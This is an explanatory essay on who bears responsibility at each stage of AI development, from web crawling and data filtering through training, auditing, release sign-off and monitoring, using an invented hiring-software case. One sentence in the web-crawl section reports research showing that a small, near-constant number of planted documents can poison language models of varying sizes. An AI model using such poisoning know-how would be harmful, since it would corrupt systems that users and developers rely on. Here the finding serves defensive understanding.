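# Responsibility at each stage of AI development, from data collection to deployment

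## What responsibility means and which stages it attaches to

Most AI systems are the work of several organisations. One gathers data, another trains a model on it, and a third uses the model on its customers, patients or job applicants. Responsibility in AI development covers which people and organisations must make sure in advance that the system works as it should, and which must answer for it if it does harm. Engineers, lawyers and philosophers all write about responsibility, but they often mean different things by it.

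Take an invented but ordinary case. A retailer advertises a warehouse job, receives two thousand applications, and screens them with a product that it licenses from a software firm. The software firm is the developer, the company that trains the model. The retailer is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model to use on real people. One applicant gets a rejection email the same evening. Working back from that email, these decisions lie behind it:

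- The retailer's hiring manager set a cut-off of 70 points out of 100 and told recruiters to open only the applications above it.
- The retailer's purchasing department chose this product over others, and the software firm's product manager had judged it ready to sell.
- Engineers at the software firm built the ranking model that gave this applicant 68.
- They trained the model on ratings that recruiters at other companies had given to earlier candidates.
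- A third firm wrote the parser, the program that turns a CV into fields such as "last employer". It missed one of the applicant's previous jobs.
- Nobody at any of the three firms decided to count rejections by sex, age or race.

Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026), in *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, found that this arrangement is typical of AI hiring. A parser can show no bias when tested alone and still contribute to discrimination once a company combines it with a particular ranking model and cut-off. Employers cannot inspect their vendors' algorithms, and vendors have little view of how employers use them, so each may believe it complies with the rules while the assembled system discriminates. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case of this kind that *Operational Agency* (2026) discusses, applicants are suing the vendor of the screening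 software over alleged disparities by race and age, among other grounds.

### The stages

A stage is a step in making or running an AI system where people make a distinct set of decisions. Engineers call the sequence of stages a pipeline because each stage uses the output of the one before it. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) and *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) divide the pipeline at slightly different points. The version below separates release from deployment because different companies often make those two decisions.

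| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | People, documents, past transactions | Raw records, such as old applications and recruiters' ratings | Data vendors, the developer's data team, or whoever kept the records for another purpose |
| Dataset assembly | Raw records | A clean, labelled dataset, split into parts for training and testing | Data scientists, annotators, experts in the field |
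| Training | Training data, a model design, often another firm's model as a starting point | A trained model | The developer's engineers and researchers |
| Testing | The trained model and data kept back from training | Performance figures and known failures | Test teams at the developer, sometimes outside auditors |
| Release | The tested model and its documentation | A product or service that others can use | The developer's managers |
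| Deployment | The released model, the deployer's settings, real cases | Scores and decisions about people | The deployer's managers and technical staff |
| Monitoring | Records of outputs, complaints, later outcomes | Repairs, retraining or withdrawal | Developer and deployer, in whatever split they have agreed |

Some easily overlooked decisions are made during data collection, when somebody chooses whom to gather data about, what to record, and which recorded fact will serve as the label, the answer the model learns to predict. Often nobody on the project makes these choices afresh, because practitioners reuse existing datasets. *Appendix A* of the risk-management guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns design and data work to data scientists and domain experts, as well as socio-cultural analysts, a job title that few small vendors are likely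 to have.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes how developers train a model many times with different settings and keep the "best" version, by a measure they chose themselves. If that measure is average accuracy, the chosen model can still do badly on a small group. Large language models are first pretrained on a very large body of data, then post-trained with examples, ratings or rewards that shape their behaviour. A screening firm may buy a model that has already been through both stages and adjust it only a little. For testing, NIST recommends that the people who verify a model be different from the people who built it.

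A ranking model produces a score, and someone must decide which scores mean rejection. In the retailer's case the hiring manager made that decision, though the software firm could have shipped a default that nobody changed. The retailer's applicants may also differ from the people in the developer's data, and Suresh and Guttag warn that nothing guarantees a match. Because buyers make many such decisions, the Center for Inclusive Change's *AI Actors Across the AI Lifecycle*, a comment on a NIST draft, proposed giving them their own stages, including procurement and grievance handling.

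The order of the stages is a simplification. Paleyes and colleagues call any such breakdown an abstraction rather than a timeline, since stages run in parallel and feed back into one another. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, interviewed 18 engineers who keep models running in companies and found that they work in a continual loop, watching the live system, finding failures, and adding those failures to the data for the next round of testing. Deployed systems also affect what data can be collected later. If the retailer hires only people who score above 70, it will have performance records only for them, and a model trained on those records will have no information about how the rejected applicants would have done. The cutoff chosen at deployment then also determines which data are collected, possibly without anyone noticing.

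### Five senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the rejection?" can mean at least five things. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart to distinguish four of them: causing an outcome, having a duty attached to one's role, being morally responsible and being legally liable. Accountability, as political scientists use the term, is a fifth.

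Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions that are together enough to produce the outcome. If the applicant would have scored 72 had the parser caught the missing job, then the parser's developers helped cause the rejection. So did the hiring manager, since a cut-off of 65 would have let the applicant through, and so did the recruiters whose old ratings shaped the scores. The test does not rank these causes or imply that anyone was at fault.

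A duty concerns what someone should do in the future. The software firm's head of testing may have a duty to compare scores across groups, and the retailer's recruiters may have a duty to catch the product's mistakes. Porter and colleagues ask whether such a duty is clear, suited to the context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. The recruiters' duty is not achievable, because they never open an application that scored below 70.

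The standard definition of accountability comes from Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, though none need follow. A vendor that posts a fairness report on its website has been transparent, but it is accountable for the report in Bovens's sense only if some particular body can question the report and act on the answers. The person who has to give the account need not be the one at fault. Cooper and colleagues point out that people can be made to answer because of their position, their ability to explain or their money. At the retailer, the person answering would probably be a director who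 has never seen the product.

Blame requires more. Porter and colleagues propose that the person must have been a cause of the outcome, able to choose otherwise, and reasonably able to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a duty or an expected standard of care. (They call this "moral accountability", using "accountability" differently from Bovens.) The software firm's product manager would meet all four conditions if they had read a test report showing that the parser drops jobs from two-column CVs and had released the product anyway to meet a deadline. The hiring manager, who could not have known about the defect, may meet only the first two.

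Liability is a legal obligation to compensate someone or accept a penalty, and its conditions vary with the area of law. Negligence, for instance, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. A court might well order the retailer to compensate the applicant even though the worst conduct was the software firm's. Jurisdictions differ in how they divide liability between such companies.

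So responsibility for one rejected application can be split among several parties: the parser's developers are among its causes, the head of testing had the duty, a director has to account for it, a product manager deserves the blame and the retailer pays. People often treat these as a single responsibility and assign it to whoever was closest to the event. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver carried criminal liability, although investigators had also documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent, but they object that she was the last in a long series of people who could have changed the outcome and that the company faced no charge.

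### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to find anyone who is responsible for it. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this problem of many hands in government, where many officials contribute in different ways to a single policy. Braham and van Hees distinguish two forms of the problem, a void, in which no individual is responsible for the outcome, and fragmentation, in which different people are responsible for different features of it. The retailer's case looks fragmented, because each person did only an identifiable part of the whole.

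Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum herself, recount that she found it at several levels: no single person in a software company makes all the development decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and a fault may lie in the hardware. The textbook example is the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) lists software errors, inadequate testing, poor interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports among the factors, any of which might have been harmless without the others.

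Machine learning increases the number of people who contribute to a system. A developer who starts from another company's pretrained model inherits all the decisions that went into it, most of them undocumented. Cooper and colleagues nevertheless consider tracing harm through such components a solvable technical problem.

A company that rents a model over the internet faces a further difficulty, because the provider can change the model at any time. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models judge startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's name and university. Four models were audited in September 2025. Within about a year, providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the access route the audit used, and the fourth showed a different pattern of bias under the same name. An investment fund using one of these models would still have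 to answer for its decisions. Facchini argues that accountability assumes that whoever explains a system also controls it, which is not the case here because the provider controls the model.

Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed when it faces the problem of many hands. It can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He considers the last the fairest. Courts often hold the organisation to account, which is much easier because nobody has to work out which employee did what.

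### Intended, foreseen and unintended consequences

An intended consequence is one that a developer, deployer or user aims at. The retailer wants a short list, and the product rejects most applicants to produce it. A foreseen consequence is one that those in charge expect or can name in advance, whether or not they want it. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent, so its developers know before release that about six in every hundred classifications will be wrong. An unintended consequence is one that nobody aimed at. Facchini cites research by Lambrecht and Tucker on software that places a job advertisement wherever it costs least and, as a result, shows it to fewer women.

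These categories overlap. The detector's wrong diagnoses are foreseen but also unintended, since no one wants them. Calling an outcome "unintended" means that no one aimed for it, whether or not anyone knew or could have found out that it would happen.

Thompson (2017) argues in *Designing Responsibility* that unintended harm is not necessarily unforeseeable. An executive can be blamed for a subordinate's mistake without having predicted that particular mistake, if mistakes of that kind were probable and a competent person would have expected them. By this standard, a developer who trains a hiring model on recruiters' ratings cannot plead ignorance merely because nobody could have predicted which applicant would be harmed.

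What counts as foreseeable also changes with experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental computer worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that spread far faster than he had expected. Whether he was negligent is debatable, given how little anyone then knew about worms. A programmer who did the same now would not have that defence. Likewise, the advertising result was harder to anticipate before researchers published it.

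### Bias and its harms

Bias here means a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a system treats or depicts groups of people. It can have causes other than a shortage of data. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose hiring model marks women as suitable much less often than men. A colleague has just fixed a smile detector that worked poorly on women by adding more pictures of women, so the engineer also collects many more examples, but the results don't change. His model learns from people's ratings of candidates, which are a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for how well qualified the candidates are. The additional ratings come from the same source, so they carry the same prejudice.

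Following work by Barocas and others, Suresh and Guttag divide the resulting harms into two types. A harm of allocation withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job or a loan, from a group. A harm of representation portrays a group in a demeaning way. Their example is a search engine that shows advertisements about criminal records more often when someone searches for African American names. The stereotype is a harm of representation even if no lender sees the advertisements. If a lender sees them and turns an applicant down as a result, that is also a harm of allocation. The difference affects who can demand an answer. A rejected applicant has a company to complain to, but a demeaning pattern in search results affects a whole group and may leave no individual with an obvious complaint.

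Naming a consequence in advance is not always enough to remove it. The developers of the skin-cancer detector can state its error rate but cannot bring it to zero. This counts against the common claim that developers can design out the consequences of AI that someone intends or foresees, while unintended ones such as bias are harder to control. The claim also implies that bias is hard to control because nobody meant it, which the hiring engineer's case gives some reason to doubt. He did not intend the bias, but he had noticed it and was trying to remove it, and he failed because of the ratings.

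## How a company gives each stage an owner

A company can settle in advance who will make each decision and who will answer for it. Otherwise, a director may have to account for a product they have never seen, and people who ask for an explanation may not get a good one. Each decision needs a named owner, a record of what the owner chose and why, a document that goes with the work to the next team, a checkpoint where somebody can stop the work, and a way to raise objections. The owner has a duty to get the decision right and to explain it afterwards, though blame and legal liability may still fall on someone else.

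The owner should be one person. *No One to Blame* (2026), an analysis of how accountability for AI breaks down, found that sharing a decision among several roles or teams brings back the problem of many hands. IBM's *Accountability*, a page of guidance for designers, holds everyone who works on an AI system accountable for considering its effects. That is a reasonable attitude to encourage, but a tester still needs to know who can delay the launch. IBM's advice to make company policies clear from the first day and keep detailed records of decisions is more useful here.

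### A responsibility table

Suppose the software firm from the hiring case builds a language-model product, an assistant that writes a half-page summary of each CV for recruiters. The firm starts from another company's pretrained model and post-trains it on summaries that human recruiters wrote. Its responsibility table might look like this:

| Stage | Decision | Owner | Record | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
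| Data collection | Whose CVs and summaries to use | Head of data | Datasheet | Privacy lawyer |
| Dataset assembly | What to delete, and what counts as a good summary | Lead data scientist | Datasheet, labelling instructions | Head of testing |
| Training | Which pretrained model to start from, which trained version to keep | Lead engineer | Training log, draft model card | Chief technology officer |
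| Testing | Which failures and groups to test, what counts as a pass | Head of testing | Test report, finished model card | Chief risk officer, if the tests are too easy |
| Release | Whether to sell the assistant | Product director | Signed note with reasons and open objections | Head of testing |
| Deployment | Whether recruiters see the summary beside the CV or instead of it | The customer's head of recruitment | Settings, instructions to recruiters | The customer's legal department |
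| Monitoring | When to repair, retrain or withdraw | Manager of the live service | Log of complaints and repairs | Head of testing, who can suspend the service |

Say the test team finds that the assistant leaves part-time jobs out of one summary in eight, which hurts applicants who worked part-time while raising children. The head of testing refuses to approve the release. The product director has promised customers a March launch and appeals to the chief executive, who may overrule the head of testing but must sign a note explaining why. If an applicant complains a year later, the firm can find out who knew about the missing jobs and who decided to sell the assistant anyway.

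The head of testing can do this only if their pay and promotion do not depend on the launch. *What's my role?* (2024), which models responsibility for safety-critical AI, adopts Thompson's advice to give conflicting responsibilities to different people or bodies and to add separate oversight bodies.

Small firms will struggle to find a separate owner for each stage in the table. In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) studied 79 job advertisements and interviewed 14 people who work in responsible AI. They identified seven occupations: two kinds of researcher, data scientist, engineer, manager, director and policy analyst. The jobs they outline include research, building tools, evaluating models and setting strategy, but not the power to stop a release. They note that often only large technology companies can afford such staff, while smaller ones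 use free guidance or hire consultants. In a firm of thirty people, the engineer who built the model may well also be the head of testing.

### The documents that go with the work

In the electronics industry, every component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset should have one too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the headings, which cover why the makers built the dataset, what it contains, how they gathered, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses suit it and which do not, how others can obtain it, and who will maintain it.

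Under each heading, the dataset's makers answer set questions. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reproduces some of them. Who created the dataset, on whose behalf, and who paid? Does it contain every possible case or only a sample? Does it identify groups, for example by gender or race? Did the information come from the people themselves or from third parties? If the answers show that all the example summaries came from recruiters at two banks, an engineer has a reason to test the assistant on nurses' CVs.

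*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that a company require a datasheet before adding any training dataset to its registry, which would also make the datasheet a checkpoint. Datasheets take considerable work to complete, and *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) counts more than fifty questions in one. Its authors completed datasheets for three popular datasets, concluded that the approach would not scale with limited resources, and wrote shorter "data briefs" for the rest.

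A model card does the same job for a trained model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), and *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (2023) lists its nine sections:

- model details
- intended use
- factors, such as the groups or conditions across which performance may vary
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative analyses
- ethical considerations
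- caveats and recommendations

*Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) explains that the model details section of a model card lists the people responsible for the model and how to reach them. The next team then knows whom to ask. The card's quantitative analyses should give results for each group. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects. For example, a rejected applicant would learn little about their own case from a model card.

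Developers of large language models now publish system cards with their new models. A system card should include the results of capability and safety tests, a description of the safeguards around the model, and the company's judgement on whether the model has crossed any of its danger thresholds. That judgement can be uncertain. Anthropic (2026) recounts in its policy's version history that, in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it reported finding it harder to rule out that its models could fully automate entry-level AI research, and that doing so took more subjective assessments than it would like. It concluded that Opus 4.6 had not reached that point.

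### The internal audit

Documents are of little use if nobody checks them before release. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out an early and detailed procedure for checking them. Outside auditors usually arrive after release and can study only a model's outputs, so the paper assigns the audit to a dedicated team of employees who have access to the data, the intermediate models and the people who made them. It follows two invented projects through the audit: a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles, and a tool that screens reports of child abuse.

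1. Scoping. The product team hands over its requirements and the company's stated principles. The auditors write an ethical review of the intended use and an assessment of whom it could harm and how badly. They hardly touch the system itself.
2. Mapping. The auditors record who worked on the system and what each person did, and they interview the engineers. They also begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and what would follow. The smile detector may fail autistic people and people from cultures with other customs about smiling. A false alarm from the screening tool may break up a family, and a missed case may leave a child injured or dead.
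3. Artifact collection. Using a checklist, the auditors gather the datasheets, model cards and design documents. If some are missing, they can make the product team write them or write them themselves. The datasheet for the smile detector's training photographs reveals that only about 22 per cent of the faces belong to people over 46.
4. Testing. The auditors try to make the system fail in the ways they listed earlier. For the screening tool they vary the details of family profiles to find out whether the model has learned to associate risk with race or poverty. They then rank each risk by its likelihood and severity.
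5. Reflection. The auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree a repair plan with the engineers. They put everything into a design history file, an idea from medical devices, whose makers must keep such files, and write a summary report. The smile detector might be retrained on more varied faces and switched off by default. The screening tool might be cancelled.

Both projects are invented, so they illustrate the procedure but cannot show that it prevents harm. Evidence that such procedures prevent harm is still scarce. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language-model applications and found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring their effects.

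Raji and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in internal auditing. Internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and their work can turn into reputation management. Engineers will ask how close to equal a system's results for different groups must be, and there is no agreed answer. The auditors' findings only inform the decision to launch, which remains with the company's leadership.

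### Who signs off at Anthropic and OpenAI

The largest developers have since written their own sign-off rules, mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, requires a Risk Report every three to six months covering all publicly deployed models and some internal ones. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

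The officer also approves relevant decisions about individual models and reviews major contracts. Since the policy calls for approval from both the officer and the chief executive, the officer could in principle block a release that the chief executive wants.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of the directors, normally learn of the decision after it is made. They must approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers. Otherwise an outside review is compulsory only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has cut important information from the public version. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance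 research institute, calls the "highly capable" condition a very high bar.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. They can choose who receives the report, and one option is an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer. A complaint about the officer also goes to a board member. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, which gives them enough information to object.

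At OpenAI, a committee of internal safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend approving deployment, further tests or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI (2026) published another framework in May to meet Californian and European rules and said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

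The advisory group therefore has less power than the head of testing in the table above, who can hold up a release until the chief executive overrules them in writing. A company can easily set advice aside when a launch is near, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that Anthropic has created real veto points but objects that it can change the policy's contents at any time, so outsiders have to trust the company. The board must approve changes and Anthropic publishes them, which limits its freedom a little. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its own three-month deadline. The lapse was trivial, and outsiders know of it only because the company checked its conduct against a written rule and published the result. But Anthropic's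 new policy also extended the interval to six months, which illustrates Mowshowitz's objection.

### Engineers who answer only for their own part

A responsibility table works only if the people named in it accept their duties and know enough to carry them out. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who build AI, including staff at eight companies, university researchers and open-source contributors. Most acknowledged that AI could do harm but thought dealing with it was someone else's job, usually at an earlier or later stage of production.

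Widder and Nafus trace this partly to modularity, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that an engineer can work on one without understanding the others. An engineer who built translation demonstrations from ready-made open-source components did not take full responsibility for those components. He expected the next engineer to deal with any bias, and he placed final responsibility on the client who deployed the service. A technical lead whose company made virtual-reality software for defence customers was glad that program managers kept him out of conversations with those customers. To Widder and Nafus, such people seemed to be describing how their work was organised rather than making excuses.

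Companies also gave ethics forms to people who could not answer them. One user-experience researcher talked to customers regularly, but software engineers filled in the ethics assessments. A speech-recognition team got questions about data storage that only the IT department could have answered. Some companies passed the work to contractors. Widder and Nafus argue that a student building cancer-detection software was badly placed to interpret any documentation, because he did not understand how X-ray machines had produced his images.

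In another case, employees had no good route for objections. A client asked for a system to track garment workers and called it "object tracking". An engineer who watched the client's videos saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the software would count their breaks as idleness. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away. This stopped the project, but it depended on one engineer having looked at the data, and the company still had no policy for the next such client.

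The sample is small and all but one of the participants were men, so the study can't show how common these attitudes are. The interviews also predate ChatGPT. But they fit with *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), in which developers said they wanted to prevent harm but ultimately passed the main responsibility to users. More recently, Chaturvedi and colleagues found that researchers whose work they reviewed often call for human oversight without specifying who reviews the output, on what evidence, and with what authority to overrule it. They add that deployed systems routinely lack a named accountable person.

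### Disclosure, and whether paperwork replaces responsibility

People outside a company can question its decisions only if they know about them. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their data, their models and how those models are used. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found an average score of about 41, down from 58 in 2024.

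| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and the effects of that use. They said more about their tests, but often too little for anyone else to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so a reader cannot tell how much of a high test score comes from answers the model had already seen.

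The index's questions and list of companies changed between editions, which may account for part of the fall, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was among the best.

A high score does not show that a company behaves well, and a sceptic could argue that the documents in this section do not either. Staff fill in forms because they must, those with the least influence often get the task, and managers can then cite the completed form as proof that somebody dealt with the problem. Chaturvedi and colleagues call transparency without accountability "publication without consequence". To avoid box-ticking, Raji and colleagues advised asking engineers to describe how they had assessed a risk instead of asking yes-or-no questions.

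Doing without records is worse. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes what happens when organisations build a system together and keep poor records. Nobody can find the point of failure or the party able to repair it, and each organisation can plausibly blame another. Accountability in Bovens's sense also requires records to ask questions about. If the software firm has no test report and no release note, its product director can say that nobody knew about the missing part-time jobs, and an investigator would have trouble proving otherwise.

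The reply is the stronger argument for keeping records, but records are not enough if nobody with authority reads them. The head of testing's report on the missing jobs protects applicants only if the head of testing can delay the release because of it. Without that power, the report would still help an applicant prove afterwards that the firm knew the jobs were missing.

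## Collecting data and assembling the dataset

The head of testing may discover that the CV assistant leaves out part-time jobs but be unable to do much about it. If the recruiters who wrote the example summaries usually skipped those jobs, the problem is in the dataset. Fixing it means going back to whoever chose the recruiters, gave them instructions and accepted their work. By then those people may have left, and the firm has a trained model it wants to sell.

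The table below lists the steps in building a dataset for a language model. Companies repeat some of them and vary the order.

| Step | Decision | Who can make it | What is hard to correct later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing sources | Which websites, books, records or people to draw on | The developer's data team, or whoever runs the crawler | Gaps, if nobody saved the missing material and it has left the web |
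| Obtaining the data | Whether to crawl, license, buy or use customers' data | The data team, with lawyers and purchasing staff | The use of a text without permission, once a model has learned from it |
| Removing duplicates | How alike two texts must be before one goes | Data engineers | Passages that the model memorised because they appeared many times |
| Filtering | What counts as poor or unsafe text | Data engineers, safety staff, or whoever wrote the filter | Missing text, especially if nobody kept the unfiltered version |
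| Mixing | How much of each source to include | The researchers who train the model | The balance of languages and subjects after pretraining |
| Labelling | What annotators should judge, and how to settle disagreements | The developer, who writes the instructions, and the annotators, who apply them | Disagreements, if the company kept only the majority answer |

Before training, a company that has kept its raw data can redo most of these steps fairly cheaply. After training, it can remove a document's influence only approximately, unless it retrains the model without that document, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model.

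### From the web to a training set

Most developers that disclose their sources start with a crawl, a large collection of web pages that a program has copied by following links. The largest free crawl comes from Common Crawl, a small Californian non-profit that has archived the web since 2008. In *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, Baack (2024) reports that Common Crawl supplied more than 80 per cent of the text for GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) still describes it as central to most AI training. Some of the biggest companies also run their own crawlers.

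Common Crawl chooses pages using a formula called harmonic centrality. A website's score is the sum of 1/d over all the other sites that link to it directly or through a chain of sites, where d is the number of links in the shortest chain. A site one link away adds 1 to the score, and a site three links away adds a third. High-scoring sites are more likely to be crawled and to have more of their pages copied. The crawl stops at around three billion pages a month because, its director told Baack, lower-ranked pages would bring in more junk. Communities with few links from the rest of the web therefore tend to be underrepresented. Common Crawl did not set out to exclude them, but later filtering cannot restore pages that the crawler never fetched.

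Developers sometimes use Common Crawl mainly because others do. BigScience, a research collaboration that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included a filtered version of it partly because leaving it out would have made the model hard to compare with earlier ones.

A developer can crawl a website without anyone's agreement, although the site's owner can post a robots.txt file asking crawlers to stay away. Licensing lets the publisher set conditions in a contract. A developer that buys data from another company doesn't deal with the source directly. *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the newspapers' claim that Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, gets around paywalls and sells scraped articles to AI firms. The papers call Brave a "dealer", according to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*.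 No court has ruled on the claim, but a careful buyer would want to know how its supplier got the articles.

Companies can also train on what their own users type or upload. The software firm in the hiring case receives thousands of real CVs, which would make excellent training data. But the applicants sent them to the retailer to get a job and have probably never heard of the software firm. Before an engineer copies the files, the firm's privacy lawyer needs to determine whether it may train on them.

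A crawl also collects whatever strangers have put online. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a small, nearly constant number of planted documents could affect models of quite different sizes.

The assemblers then clean the text. They delete identical pages and nearly identical passages, and usually keep only certain languages, most often English. They also use word lists to remove pages that contain particular terms. Some developers filter out dangerous knowledge as well. A quality classifier compares each page with a reference collection, such as Wikipedia, and drops pages that are too different. For a dataset called the Pile, the reference collection was pages that Reddit users had shared and upvoted at least three times. Baack notes that its makers set the pass mark to get a dataset of the size they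 needed, so whether a page passed depended partly on the target size.

Finally, they mix the crawl with smaller collections that they trust more, such as books, scientific papers and Wikipedia.

### What filters remove by accident

Google researchers made C4, one of the most widely reused datasets, by cleaning part of Common Crawl. They dropped every page containing a word from a public list of obscene terms, mainly to remove pornography. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) found that this filter removed text by or about minorities at higher rates. It deleted about 42 per cent of documents in African American English, compared with 6 per cent of those in the English that classifiers associate with white Americans.

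Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, checked this again by comparing C4 with a version that had not been filtered with the word list. Filtering cut the dataset from 395 million documents to 365 million, or about 8 per cent. It cut documents in African American Language, the variety of English that many Black Americans speak, from 447,032 to 280,604, or 37 per cent. The researchers also tested 16 newer automated filters, and 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream white English.

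These counts are rough because a classifier picked out the documents. When native speakers read a sample, they found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The word list partly achieved its makers' aim, because the annotators judged the filtered texts inappropriate or stereotyped less often than the unfiltered ones. They still objected to more than a quarter of the filtered texts.

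*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested the same word list and three other filters on sentences from a 2024 crawl. Among sentences flagged by at least one of the four filters, the word list flagged 76.8 per cent of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5 per cent of those mentioning cisgender people. The shares for all sentences would be much lower. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged a slightly smaller share of the sentences mentioning transgender people (3.5 per cent) than of those mentioning cisgender people (5.7 per cent).

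Replacing the word list with a quality classifier does not solve the problem, and may just change which people are filtered out most. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how many mentions of named people each filter removed. The word list removed 4.2 per cent of mentions of Western women and 2.3 per cent of mentions of Western men. A classifier that favoured pages like those popular on Reddit removed far more mentions of everyone, including 33 per cent of mentions of Western women and 45 per cent of mentions of Western men.

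The makers of C4 could reasonably say that they had not expected this effect. Dodge and colleagues published their results in 2021, so a developer who uses the same word list today should foresee the effect, even without intending it. The engineer who owns the filter can easily measure it by running the filter on samples of text about different groups and counting what it would delete. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing those rates along with the word list.

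Few companies publish anything close to that. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that most recent developers had not released their filters. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, among others, did not mention filtering for harmful content. Google's report on its Gemma models covered it in a general sentence or two.

### Why collectors and assemblers disclaim each other's duties

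Common Crawl deliberately leaves hate speech and pornography in its archive. Its director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech in a particular country needs that material, and that anyone who wants to change a model's behaviour should do it "at the point of use, not at the point of ingestion". Common Crawl's terms of use also require users to cover its legal costs and losses.

CHANCE's *Who is Accountable for Data Bias?*, an essay by a data scientist, points out that collectors do not know what others will build with their data. For example, a page that would harm a children's chatbot may be what a historian needs. The essay proposes that the people at each stage answer for their own work and check what the previous stage passed to them.

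Downstream companies often do little checking. Baack observes that developers in a hurry to train a model made the popular filtered versions of Common Crawl. They did not update their filters after publication, even when others found faults, and other developers later reused the filtered datasets. Each party can then shift responsibility to another. The collector says that filtering is up to users, the assembler says that the text was already public, and a company that downloads the finished dataset assumes that somebody has cleaned it.

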